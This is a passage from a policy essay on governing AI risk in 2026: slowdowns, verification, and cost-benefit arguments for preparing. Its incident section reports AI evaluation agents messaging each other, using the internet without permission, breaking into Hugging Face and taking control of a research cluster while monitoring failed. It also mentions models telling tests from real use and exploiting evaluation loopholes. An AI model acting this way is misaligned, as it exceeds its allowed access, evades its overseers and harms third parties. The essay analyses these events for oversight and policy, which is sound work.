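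To some extent the companies have taken up Sacks's dare to slow down on their own. OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence either way.

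The suspicion is a good reason to stop companies from writing the rules or choosing their own inspectors, but Karpf himself calls the current race between unregulated companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

### If only one company slows down

Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 points and the other gets none. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 point instead of 3.

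Amodei replies that caution attracts good staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. If a reputation for caution were worth 2 extra points, each company would slow down even if the other raced. There is some evidence for this effect. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But hosting a few evaluators is a much smaller burden than months of delay, so rivals may let evaluators in without slowing down.

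The companies cannot simply agree to slow down together, either. In his September essay, Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law generally treats an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a harm to customers. A government could make an exception for safety, but it would then have to ensure the companies did not use it to fix prices.

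### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Amodei proposes to address the problem of verification by putting evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. METR's work at Anthropic shows that this can produce useful findings but depends heavily on the company's goodwill. METR took no payment, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, which an inspector would need to know. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies in future.

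Disagreements over measurement can matter even when everyone is honest. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the claim was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If crossing a threshold meant months of delay, companies would have a strong reason to report a number just below it.

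A law could give evaluators a right to see the evidence and could stop companies from ending an evaluation they disliked. The evaluators could report to a regulator in confidence, so trade secrets would not have to become public. But no American law can guarantee access to a Chinese laboratory, so an international slowdown would have to rely more on evidence visible from outside, such as chip sales and electricity use.

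### What to do with the time

Amodei thought slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He writes that studying the models of the time for signs of dangerous behaviour was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two of work on alignment would greatly reduce the risk.

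That is a plan for AI companies, and governments need one too. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. It also wants the White House to define each agency's responsibilities. Anthropic's own framework includes early warning of disease outbreaks and replacing old software in critical infrastructure. Loss of control over AI gives people the strongest reason to slow down, but Anthropic concedes that plans for coping with it are "less developed".

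The AI companies' proposals also set the wrong conditions for progress if the aim is to let institutions catch up. Amodei's wait ends after a fixed number of days, and OpenAI's limits would loosen when developers had better safeguards and people had become more capable. Neither company would have to wait until hospitals had secured their computers or a regulator had hired enough experts.

Suppose institutions need ten years to prepare at their present rate, and AI will reach some dangerous level in four. Halving the pace of AI would give them eight years, which is still too few. Doubling the rate at which they prepare would cut the time they need to five years, but they would have only four. If governments did both, institutions would be ready with three years to spare.

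## Whether disbelief or delay changes the risk

Governments that slow AI down or prepare for it give up money and time, and they would waste both if the danger were imaginary. Critics of dismissal reply that a danger does not shrink because a president stops believing in it, but this is true of only some dangers.

Some risks, such as a bank run, depend on what people believe about them, while others, such as an asteroid on course for the Earth, do not. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank that fails because its depositors come to believe that it will. The bank has lent out most of their money and cannot repay everyone at once, so each person who rushes to withdraw gives others more reason to do the same. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, points out that the bank was a parable and that Merton's main application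 was racial discrimination.

If AI were like Merton's bank, where fear was the whole danger, Trump would be right to tell people not to worry. Even then, preparation can do more than reassurance. To stop bank runs, governments removed the reason to run by insuring deposits, rather than relying on reassurance.

The risk from AI depends partly on what its builders believe, because their beliefs affect how fast they build, what they check and who ends up in charge. This puts AI somewhere between a bank run, which fear alone can cause, and an asteroid, whose path doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

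### How concern could raise the risk

Concern about AI could feed a race to build it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, describes how the United States and China believe that superintelligence would put the winner beyond challenge and that losing the race would threaten their existence. A government that thinks this way will not want to stop for safety tests. The MIT researcher Peter Slattery, interviewed by Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

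However, belief in AI's power drives the race, not belief in its danger. Trump believes AI is powerful but dismisses its danger, so he still has reason to hurry, but less reason for caution. Disbelief in the danger would slow the race only if leaders also stopped believing the race was worth winning, and renaming AI "super intelligence" is unlikely to weaken that belief.

Warnings about a technology can also attract people and money to it. Sam Altman, for example, warned about superhuman machine intelligence in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI the same year. Investors who hear that a technology could overpower humanity may mainly conclude that it will be valuable.

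The third worry is that frightened governments will take powers they should not have. The economist Tyler Cowen has long made this objection, and in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) he argues that people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. The sudden order to cut off Claude Fable 5 is a recent example of alarmed officials using such power. In the worst case, a government might take over the most capable models in a panic and then keep them for its own purposes.

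### How concern could lower it

Concern about AI risk has also made some companies more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, records that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies also published or updated plans that year for managing the risks of more capable models.

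Nobody knows how many attacks these safeguards have prevented, and they may have prevented none. Warnings are generally hard to judge because, if people act on one and the disaster does not happen, the warning looks foolish whether or not it was right.

Concern also leads institutions to fund monitoring and staff. A security agency that takes AI-driven attacks seriously will hire people to look for them, who may find the first one while it is still small. Many of these measures have no obvious way of making the danger worse.

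### When dismissal would do better

An example with invented figures, which are not estimates of the risk from AI, shows how large the harmful effects of concern would have to be to justify dismissal. In this example, a disaster has a probability p of 2% and would cause a loss L of 1,000 in arbitrary units. Preparation costs C = 2 in the same units and reduces the loss by e = 30% if the disaster happens.

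A government that does not prepare faces an expected loss of pL = 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. One that prepares pays 2 and faces an expected loss of 0.02 × 700 = 14, for a total of 16. Preparation is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents, epL, exceeds its cost, C, so p must be greater than C/(eL) = 2/300, or about 0.67%. A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.5% would be right to refuse this preparation, though not necessarily a cheaper one.

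So far, p has not depended on the government's beliefs. If the concern that leads the government to prepare also raises p by d, its total becomes 2 + (0.02 + d) × 700. This equals the total of 20 under dismissal when d is about 0.57 percentage points. If d is larger, dismissal does better.

| Effect of concern on the probability | New probability | Expected total with preparation | Expected total with dismissal |
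|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 1% | 9 | 20 |
| None | 2% | 16 | 20 |
| Raises it by 0.57 points | 2.57% | 20 | 20 |
| Raises it by half | 3% | 23 | 20 |

The critics' claim that disbelief can never reduce the danger is therefore too strong. An increase of 0.57 points is more than a quarter of the original risk. That is a lot for one government's worries to add, but it isn't absurd if those worries set off an arms race.

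Even so, the table favors dismissal because it rests on the assumption that a government can undo the effects of others' concern by not being concerned itself. If other countries are already racing, the probability is 3% whatever this government believes, and it would lose 30 on average if it did nothing and 23 if it prepared. The table also treats preparing and raising the alarm as a single choice, but a government that quietly trains its staff and replaces old software can get the total of 16 without frightening anyone into a race.

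The possible harms of concern are thus a better argument against talk of winner-takes-all races and emergency powers than against preparation.

### Whether uncertainty is reassuring

The calculation needs a value for p, and Cowen doubts that anyone can supply one. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, an essay that first appeared on his blog in March 2023, he observes that nobody foresaw at the start where printing or fossil fuels would lead. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He also thinks that arguing about the distant future makes people gloomier than they should be, because it is much easier to describe how everything could blow up than how a transformed society would hold together.

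The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Alexander, 2023), where MR stands for Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Nobody would take comfort in being unable to predict what it would do.

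Alexander then tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work. The first is that new inventions have a good record, since there have been perhaps a hundred major ones and none has killed everyone. Alexander answers that one could instead look at the dozen or so times when a more intelligent species succeeded a less intelligent one among humanity's ancestors, and that the older species disappeared each time. His history is too simple, because a species can also evolve into its successor rather than be killed off by it. But he is right that the answer depends on which record one chooses, and Thierer's list of panics has the same weakness.

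The second is to count possibilities, but anyone can lower the resulting estimate by listing more of them. If extinction is one of a hundred things that AI might bring, the argument goes, perhaps its chance is only 1%. The aliens might want to study humanity, buy uranium or hand out gingerbread, but listing these possibilities does not make an attack less likely.

The third is to treat anything unproven as having no chance of happening. Alexander recalls that early in the COVID pandemic, people said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans. Nobody had done the studies, so there was no evidence either way.

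Alexander makes his own mistake when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone might be totally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little. Only one of these can happen, yet his rule would give them probabilities that add up to 150%. He based his own estimate of extinction at the time, 33%, on arguments about AI rather than on ignorance.

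He also leaves out the best part of Cowen's case. Cowen expects great upheaval, and argues that the stable world in which most living Americans grew up is ending anyway. People can choose only whether their risky future includes the benefits of AI, and he fears that waiting would mean getting a "more Chinese" version of the technology. On this view, uncertainty about AI is no reason to prefer a halt.

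This is a reasonable argument against stopping AI, but not against preparing for it. Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. He is also less agnostic than he recommends. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which nobody can foresee if the effects of a new technology are unforeseeable.

A leader who is unsure of p can still do the calculation by averaging over the values p might have. For example, a leader might be 80% sure that there is no danger but think there is a 20% chance that p is 4%. The average is 0.2 × 4%, or 0.8%, which is still above the threshold of 0.67%, so this leader should prepare despite thinking the warnings are probably nonsense.

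### What experts expect precautions to achieve

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) quantify the effect of taking action. Their team, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

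The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, but each estimated severity only for the kinds they knew about. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or similarly large harm to something less measurable, such as democracy. They made these estimates once assuming business as usual, in which organisations and governments add no new precautions against AI, and once assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

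| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigation, it was that high for only five, but no risk fell below 5%. These percentages cannot be added up, because one event could count under several headings. The experts therefore expected precautions to reduce the risks substantially but not eliminate them.

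The respondents' answers on competition are particularly relevant to the fear that concern about AI risk intensifies the AI race. They thought mitigation would more than halve the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics. But they were imagining sensible measures, and a panicked government might not choose those.

The absolute figures are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, who tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the gap may come from definitions, since one of those tournaments counted only events that killed hundreds of millions of people. The survey's financial threshold for a catastrophe, $100 billion, is also low compared with its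 threshold of a million deaths. At roughly $10 million a life, which is close to the figures American agencies use to evaluate regulations, a million deaths would be equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times as much. Some experts may have been thinking mostly of very expensive cyberattacks.

The difference between the two scenarios is hard to interpret because the researchers described mitigation in one sentence, so each expert may have imagined different policies. They also did not ask which measures would work or how much they would cost. The survey is evidence that specialists believe precautions would help, but it does not measure how much they would help.

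Still, the result does not depend on the experts being well calibrated. If their figures for dangerous capabilities were ten times too high, mitigation would lower the chance of catastrophe from 2.15% to 1.2%. With a loss of 1,000, as in the invented example, that reduction would be worth 9.5, far more than the assumed cost of 2. Business as usual would be the better choice only if the error were much larger or the precautions much more expensive.

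The survey also suggests why the organisations best able to act may not do so. The experts thought users and the public were most vulnerable to AI risks, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governments were most responsible for dealing with them. A company that would bear only a tenth of the loss in the example would find preparation worthwhile only if p were above 6.7%, rather than 0.67%. It could fully believe the public warnings and still decide that doing nothing was in its own interest.

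### Waiting for a warning

A leader may accept that AI is risky and still want more evidence before spending money. People who take this view often expect a warning shot, a harmful but limited incident showing that a larger danger is real. Observers disagree about whether the incidents of 2026 qualify. Waiting for a warning shot can be sensible, as the same invented figures show.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a warning and the disaster never comes without one. The overall chance of disaster is still 2%, so it is 20% once a warning has arrived. A government that waits pays for preparation only if the warning comes, so its average preparation cost is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 instead of 2. If late preparation still cuts the loss by 30%, the expected total is 0.2 + 14 = 14.2, which is better than the 16 for acting immediately.

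But late preparation is rarely that good, because training people and replacing equipment take time. If it cuts the loss by a share f, the expected total from waiting is 0.2 + 20 × (1 − f), which is below 16 only if f is more than 21%. If preparing late is half as effective as preparing early, f is 15% and the total is 17.2.

Assuming that every disaster gives a warning strongly favours waiting. If the government notices a warning before only a share w of disasters, w × f has to exceed 21% for waiting to be the better choice. Even if late preparation worked as well as early preparation, the government would need to notice a warning before more than 70% of disasters.

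Kapoor and Narayanan predict that dangerous behaviour will first appear while it is fairly harmless, which is a reason to expect a high w. But Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release, which is a reason to expect a low w.

People can also mistake a run of good luck for evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. A shuttle with a 5% chance of exploding on each launch would still have a 63% chance of surviving nine launches (0.95⁹), so nine successes are weak evidence that the tenth will be safe.

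A warning may also do a lot of damage itself. If it causes a loss of 50, and early preparation would have cut that by 30% too, the expected total loss is 19.5 for acting now and 25.2 − 20f for waiting. Waiting is then better only if late preparation cuts the main loss by more than 28.5%, almost as much as the 30% from early preparation.

### Acting too early and acting too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem of timing in 1980, before modern AI, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society could easily change its course but does not know enough about the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in a book quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change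 how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, cities had grown up around the car and few people could do without driving.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI's abilities grow quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped bring this idea into American state policy, repeats the warning that a sudden leap in abilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm. In that case, f in the example would be zero, and waiting would be slightly worse than never preparing.

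The danger of acting too early is just as real. If the government chooses badly and its preparation cuts the loss by only 10%, the expected total is 20, no better than doing nothing. For instance, a rule written in 2023 and based only on the computing power used in a model's initial training would have become less useful, because developers have since made many of their improvements in later stages.

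Collingridge thought the solution to his dilemma was to make decisions easy to correct. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but ignore his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure. A hospital could follow this advice without knowing in advance how its AI system will fail, by making sure it can switch to another supplier, or back to paper, within a day.

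Casper and colleagues offer a different solution by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on releasing certain models. Process rules govern how they do it, for example by making them register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting sooner, because reports give governments better evidence. A badly chosen threshold also does less harm in a registration rule, where it means unnecessary paperwork for some companies, than in a ban, where the public may lose something useful.

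They also argue that demands for more evidence can be a way to avoid action, as they were for cigarette companies, and they quote a 1990 paper that called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. This history is a good reason to ask people who want to wait what evidence would change their minds and who is collecting it. It does not show that people who want to wait are wrong about AI, since people have also asked for more evidence when the existing evidence was poor.

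Casper and colleagues probably understate the downside of process rules when they call it practically negligible. A government that holds confidential reports on every frontier model has more power over the companies that wrote them, and someone may steal the reports. These risks are good reasons to limit who can see the information, but much weaker reasons not to collect it.

### Whether cooperation needs a crisis

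Delay may be unavoidable for international agreements on AI. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding agreements are close to impossible at present, because the United States and China put national advantage first and each has reasons to refuse outside control. They think rapid progress may become feasible only when inaction becomes too damaging. This could happen after what political scientists call a focusing event, a rare and highly visible shock that breaks down resistance to change, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety.

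They do not want a crisis, and they warn that one would not necessarily lead to good rules. For that to happen, governments would have to see the event as a common threat rather than an isolated failure, accept someone's authority to respond, have existing institutions to work through, and keep an interest in the reforms afterwards. The opportunity would also be short, because attention fades and old interests regain influence.

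Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from the 2008 financial crisis that major powers cooperate most easily when they all suffer alike and the cause is clear. An AI crisis could easily fail to meet these conditions. An AI-driven attack on one country's power grid would hurt that country alone, and its government might blame a rival. Experts disagreed about what the Hugging Face breach had revealed, though its basic facts were not in dispute.

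The claim that cooperation needs a crisis is uncertain. The paper's main cases are all crises, so they cannot show how often governments have agreed without one. American and Chinese officials were planning to meet in September 2026, which suggests that governments can at least hold discussions without waiting for a catastrophe.

If binding agreements have to wait, governments can still do part of the work beforehand. Chatham House suggests drafting crisis agreements now and leaving the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until countries need to approve the agreements. It also proposes extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to shocks caused by AI.

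In the invented example, a government could instead spend 0.5 now on plans and a few trained staff, and the other 1.5 only if a warning comes. If the early spending lets late preparation cut the loss by 28%, the expected total is 0.5 + 0.15 + 14.4 = 15.05, which is lower than the 16 for preparing fully at once. But the approach is better only if the government notices a warning before at least 83% of disasters. It therefore suits measures that would be expensive or oppressive to keep in force all the time, such as an emergency power to shut down AI systems. It doesn't work for backups, which have to exist before the attack.

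## How AI companies and security agencies handled the incidents of 2026

Crisis plans are of little use if nobody notices the crisis. Hugging Face discovered in July 2026 that AI agents had broken into its systems, and it stopped them within days. OpenAI, which was running the agents, did not realise they were its own until a week after the break-in ended.

### What OpenAI noticed

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), released on 26 August. The dates of the break-in come from Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), which quotes Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports the contact on 17 July.

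| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and agents using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity knocks out an internal service |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and the agents start exchanging messages again |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement |
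| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's worst failure was in late May, when one of its teams saw the warning signs but the news did not reach anyone who could have stopped the tests. The company did not make the connection until almost eight weeks later. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the messages. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages, and testing resumed. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

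There was plenty of activity to notice, as the research groups METR and Redwood Research later identified 1,200 agents that had sent a total of 70,000 messages. Of those agents, 700 joined the attack. But four people familiar with OpenAI's methods told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. With that much data, most of the monitoring has to be automated.

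OpenAI already had software that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flags anything suspicious. The company was using it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because researchers had by then tuned their monitoring to the behaviour in this incident. Still, extending a working tool to more evaluations is much easier than inventing one.

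The evaluations also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models, because OpenAI wanted to find out how well the models could hack. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. This is reassuring about the public product. But OpenAI had guarded its test environment less closely than that product, and companies need to guard the test environment more closely because they have good reasons to keep testing models without safeguards.

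The delay also left OpenAI exposed. After 13 July the agents turned back to the company's network, where Hugging Face could do nothing to stop them, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster.

Reuters had reported much of this on 24 July, a month before OpenAI published its account. An OpenAI spokeswoman alleged "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were. OpenAI's report later confirmed the main finding, that the company had been unaware of the break-in for about a week. Reuters' sources dated the first contact between the companies to around 20 July, but OpenAI dates it to 17 July. The earlier contact does not reflect well on OpenAI, which was asking the company its own agents had broken into whether its data were safe.

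### How Hugging Face stopped the attack

Hugging Face found the intruders by using AI to separate signs of an attack from the daily noise in its security data. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it then closed the weakness the intruders had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and brought in outside specialists. It told the public three days after the break-in ended, while it was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer data. A 23-page technical report, which a reporter for Fortune (2026) likened to a science-fiction novel, followed on 29 July.

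The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes any day of the week, which suggests its weekend coverage had been weaker.

When Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial frontier models to analyze the attack logs, the models' safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers. It helped them reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. The episode is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that restrictions on AI take tools away from defenders, although Hugging Face said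 it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its "trusted access" programme, which gives approved defenders more use of its models' hacking capabilities (OpenAI, 2026). This access would have been more useful to Hugging Face two weeks earlier, so any hospital or bank that may need such help should apply before an intrusion occurs.

However, Hugging Face is not a typical victim, because it employs AI engineers, owns suitable computers and could switch models during an emergency. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) raises concerns about utilities, hospitals and financial firms, many of which have none of these advantages. The company's success is good evidence that a well-prepared organisation can stop an attack by AI agents, but we can infer little from it about how a county hospital would do.

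### What the government did

Hugging Face had already called the FBI when OpenAI told it that OpenAI's agent was responsible. The bureau declined to comment to Reuters and Fox Business, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who had suspected a leading AI company because the agent was so sophisticated. He was right, but there was no obvious place to report his suspicion. An agency with a contact at each frontier developer could have asked them all on 16 July to check their logs.

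The White House knew of the incident by 23 July. An official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (*Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing. They complained that the company "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" and raised the problem of safeguards that lock out defenders (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Altman was in Washington that week, pressing for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model.

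In June, officials ordered Anthropic to cut off a model because of what it might do. In July, after OpenAI's models had attacked another company, their public response was to take briefings. Officials may have done more in private, and OpenAI had by then stopped the tests itself. But the difference between the two responses does not suggest they were working from a plan.

OpenAI was probably not obliged to report the incident to any state either. An official at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" in the state's frontier AI law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that existing state laws arguably did not apply. They also listed basic questions that the government could not yet answer,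 such as what instructions the agents had received. Forlini points out that OpenAI's August report still left out the prompt. California's attorney general has opened an investigation. OpenAI, which once fought the state's law, now wants it strengthened (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

The federal government chose a voluntary approach. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the final version of the White House's framework for frontier models contained no process for reporting incidents to the public. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross explained the administration's thinking at a security conference in Las Vegas in August. He said AI is moving so fast that overly prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours, and that he would rather build a flexible system in which companies and government share information (CIO Dive, 2026).

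This is a sensible objection to rules that prescribe particular technical defences, but not to a duty to report, which need not mention any technique. A requirement that companies report when their agents break into somebody else's computers will make sense for a long time.

The government's own experts may also have started sharing less information. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its test results for frontier models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). If the reports were right, hospitals and small companies lost a source of independent warnings less than a month before the Hugging Face attack became public.

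### The pause in training

OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July. It later locked away the research model that had led the attack. In early August it told the White House that it would delay a new model, Astra, which was not involved in the attack (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

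OpenAI has given slightly different reasons for pausing the training. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy for dangerous capabilities. In a later post about Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden the systems on which it trains models. Both reasons could well be true, but they have different implications for preparedness. The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the "Critical" level before anyone knew which model would reach it or when. If that commitment caused the pause, this is a rare case of an AI company obeying a demanding rule it had written in advance.

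A company can also rewrite such a rule. Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that the company withdrew the promise in February 2026. In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies were slowing some of their work, but neither was stopping.

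OpenAI's largest training run was on hold for more than two weeks and restarted on 28 August under new security requirements. The pause gave the company time to better isolate its test systems and extend its monitoring, but it was far too short to help anyone outside the company.

The most useful change may be to the rules about who can act. OpenAI is clarifying when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. After one of the most severe alerts, the people on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In May, by contrast, the tests continued because nobody had shown that they were dangerous.

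Software can still do a lot in half an hour. If the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log were spread evenly over three days, the agents took about 120 recorded actions every 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants the most serious alerts to shut down a run automatically. Some false alarms would interrupt runs, but interrupting an internal test does much less harm than shutting down a product that customers depend on.

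### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a small group of security researchers and technology companies so that they could find and repair flaws in their software first.

The government learned about Mythos before any disaster occurred. Politico (2026) reports that Amodei discussed the model at the White House with the Treasury Secretary, the chief of staff and Cairncross, and that officials sent technology and security companies a list of technical and policy questions. In late April, Anthropic and OpenAI separately briefed the staff of a House committee in classified sessions. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) adds that both companies were working to give federal agencies access to their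 advanced models.

Defenders had a head start of about two months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public on 9 June. Their head start over criminals was probably longer, because Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Criminals would have had to get past those safeguards or wait for another developer to catch up. Using public evidence, the research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On that trend, other developers' models would have caught up by about November.

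The value of a head start depends on how fast people install repairs. An organisation that fixes 30% of its remaining flaws each month still has 49% of its original flaws after two months (0.7²) and 8% after seven (0.7⁷). One that fixes 10% a month still has 48% after seven months. These rates are invented to illustrate why a careful release by the developer helps a slow organisation so little.

Glasswing is the best example from 2026 of preparation by an AI company, although nobody can count the attacks it prevented. It depended entirely on the judgement of Anthropic, which recognised the danger, held the model back and chose who would have access. A less careful developer could have released the same model to everyone in April.

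### The autumn attacks

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The NCSC thought their methods were familiar but had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

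Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). The daily rate was nearly eight times as high. Experts suspect that AI was involved in many of the cases, but the regulator's figures don't show which tools the attackers used. The number of separate attacks may also have risen less than the number of reports, because one attack on a shared supplier could lead dozens of companies to file.

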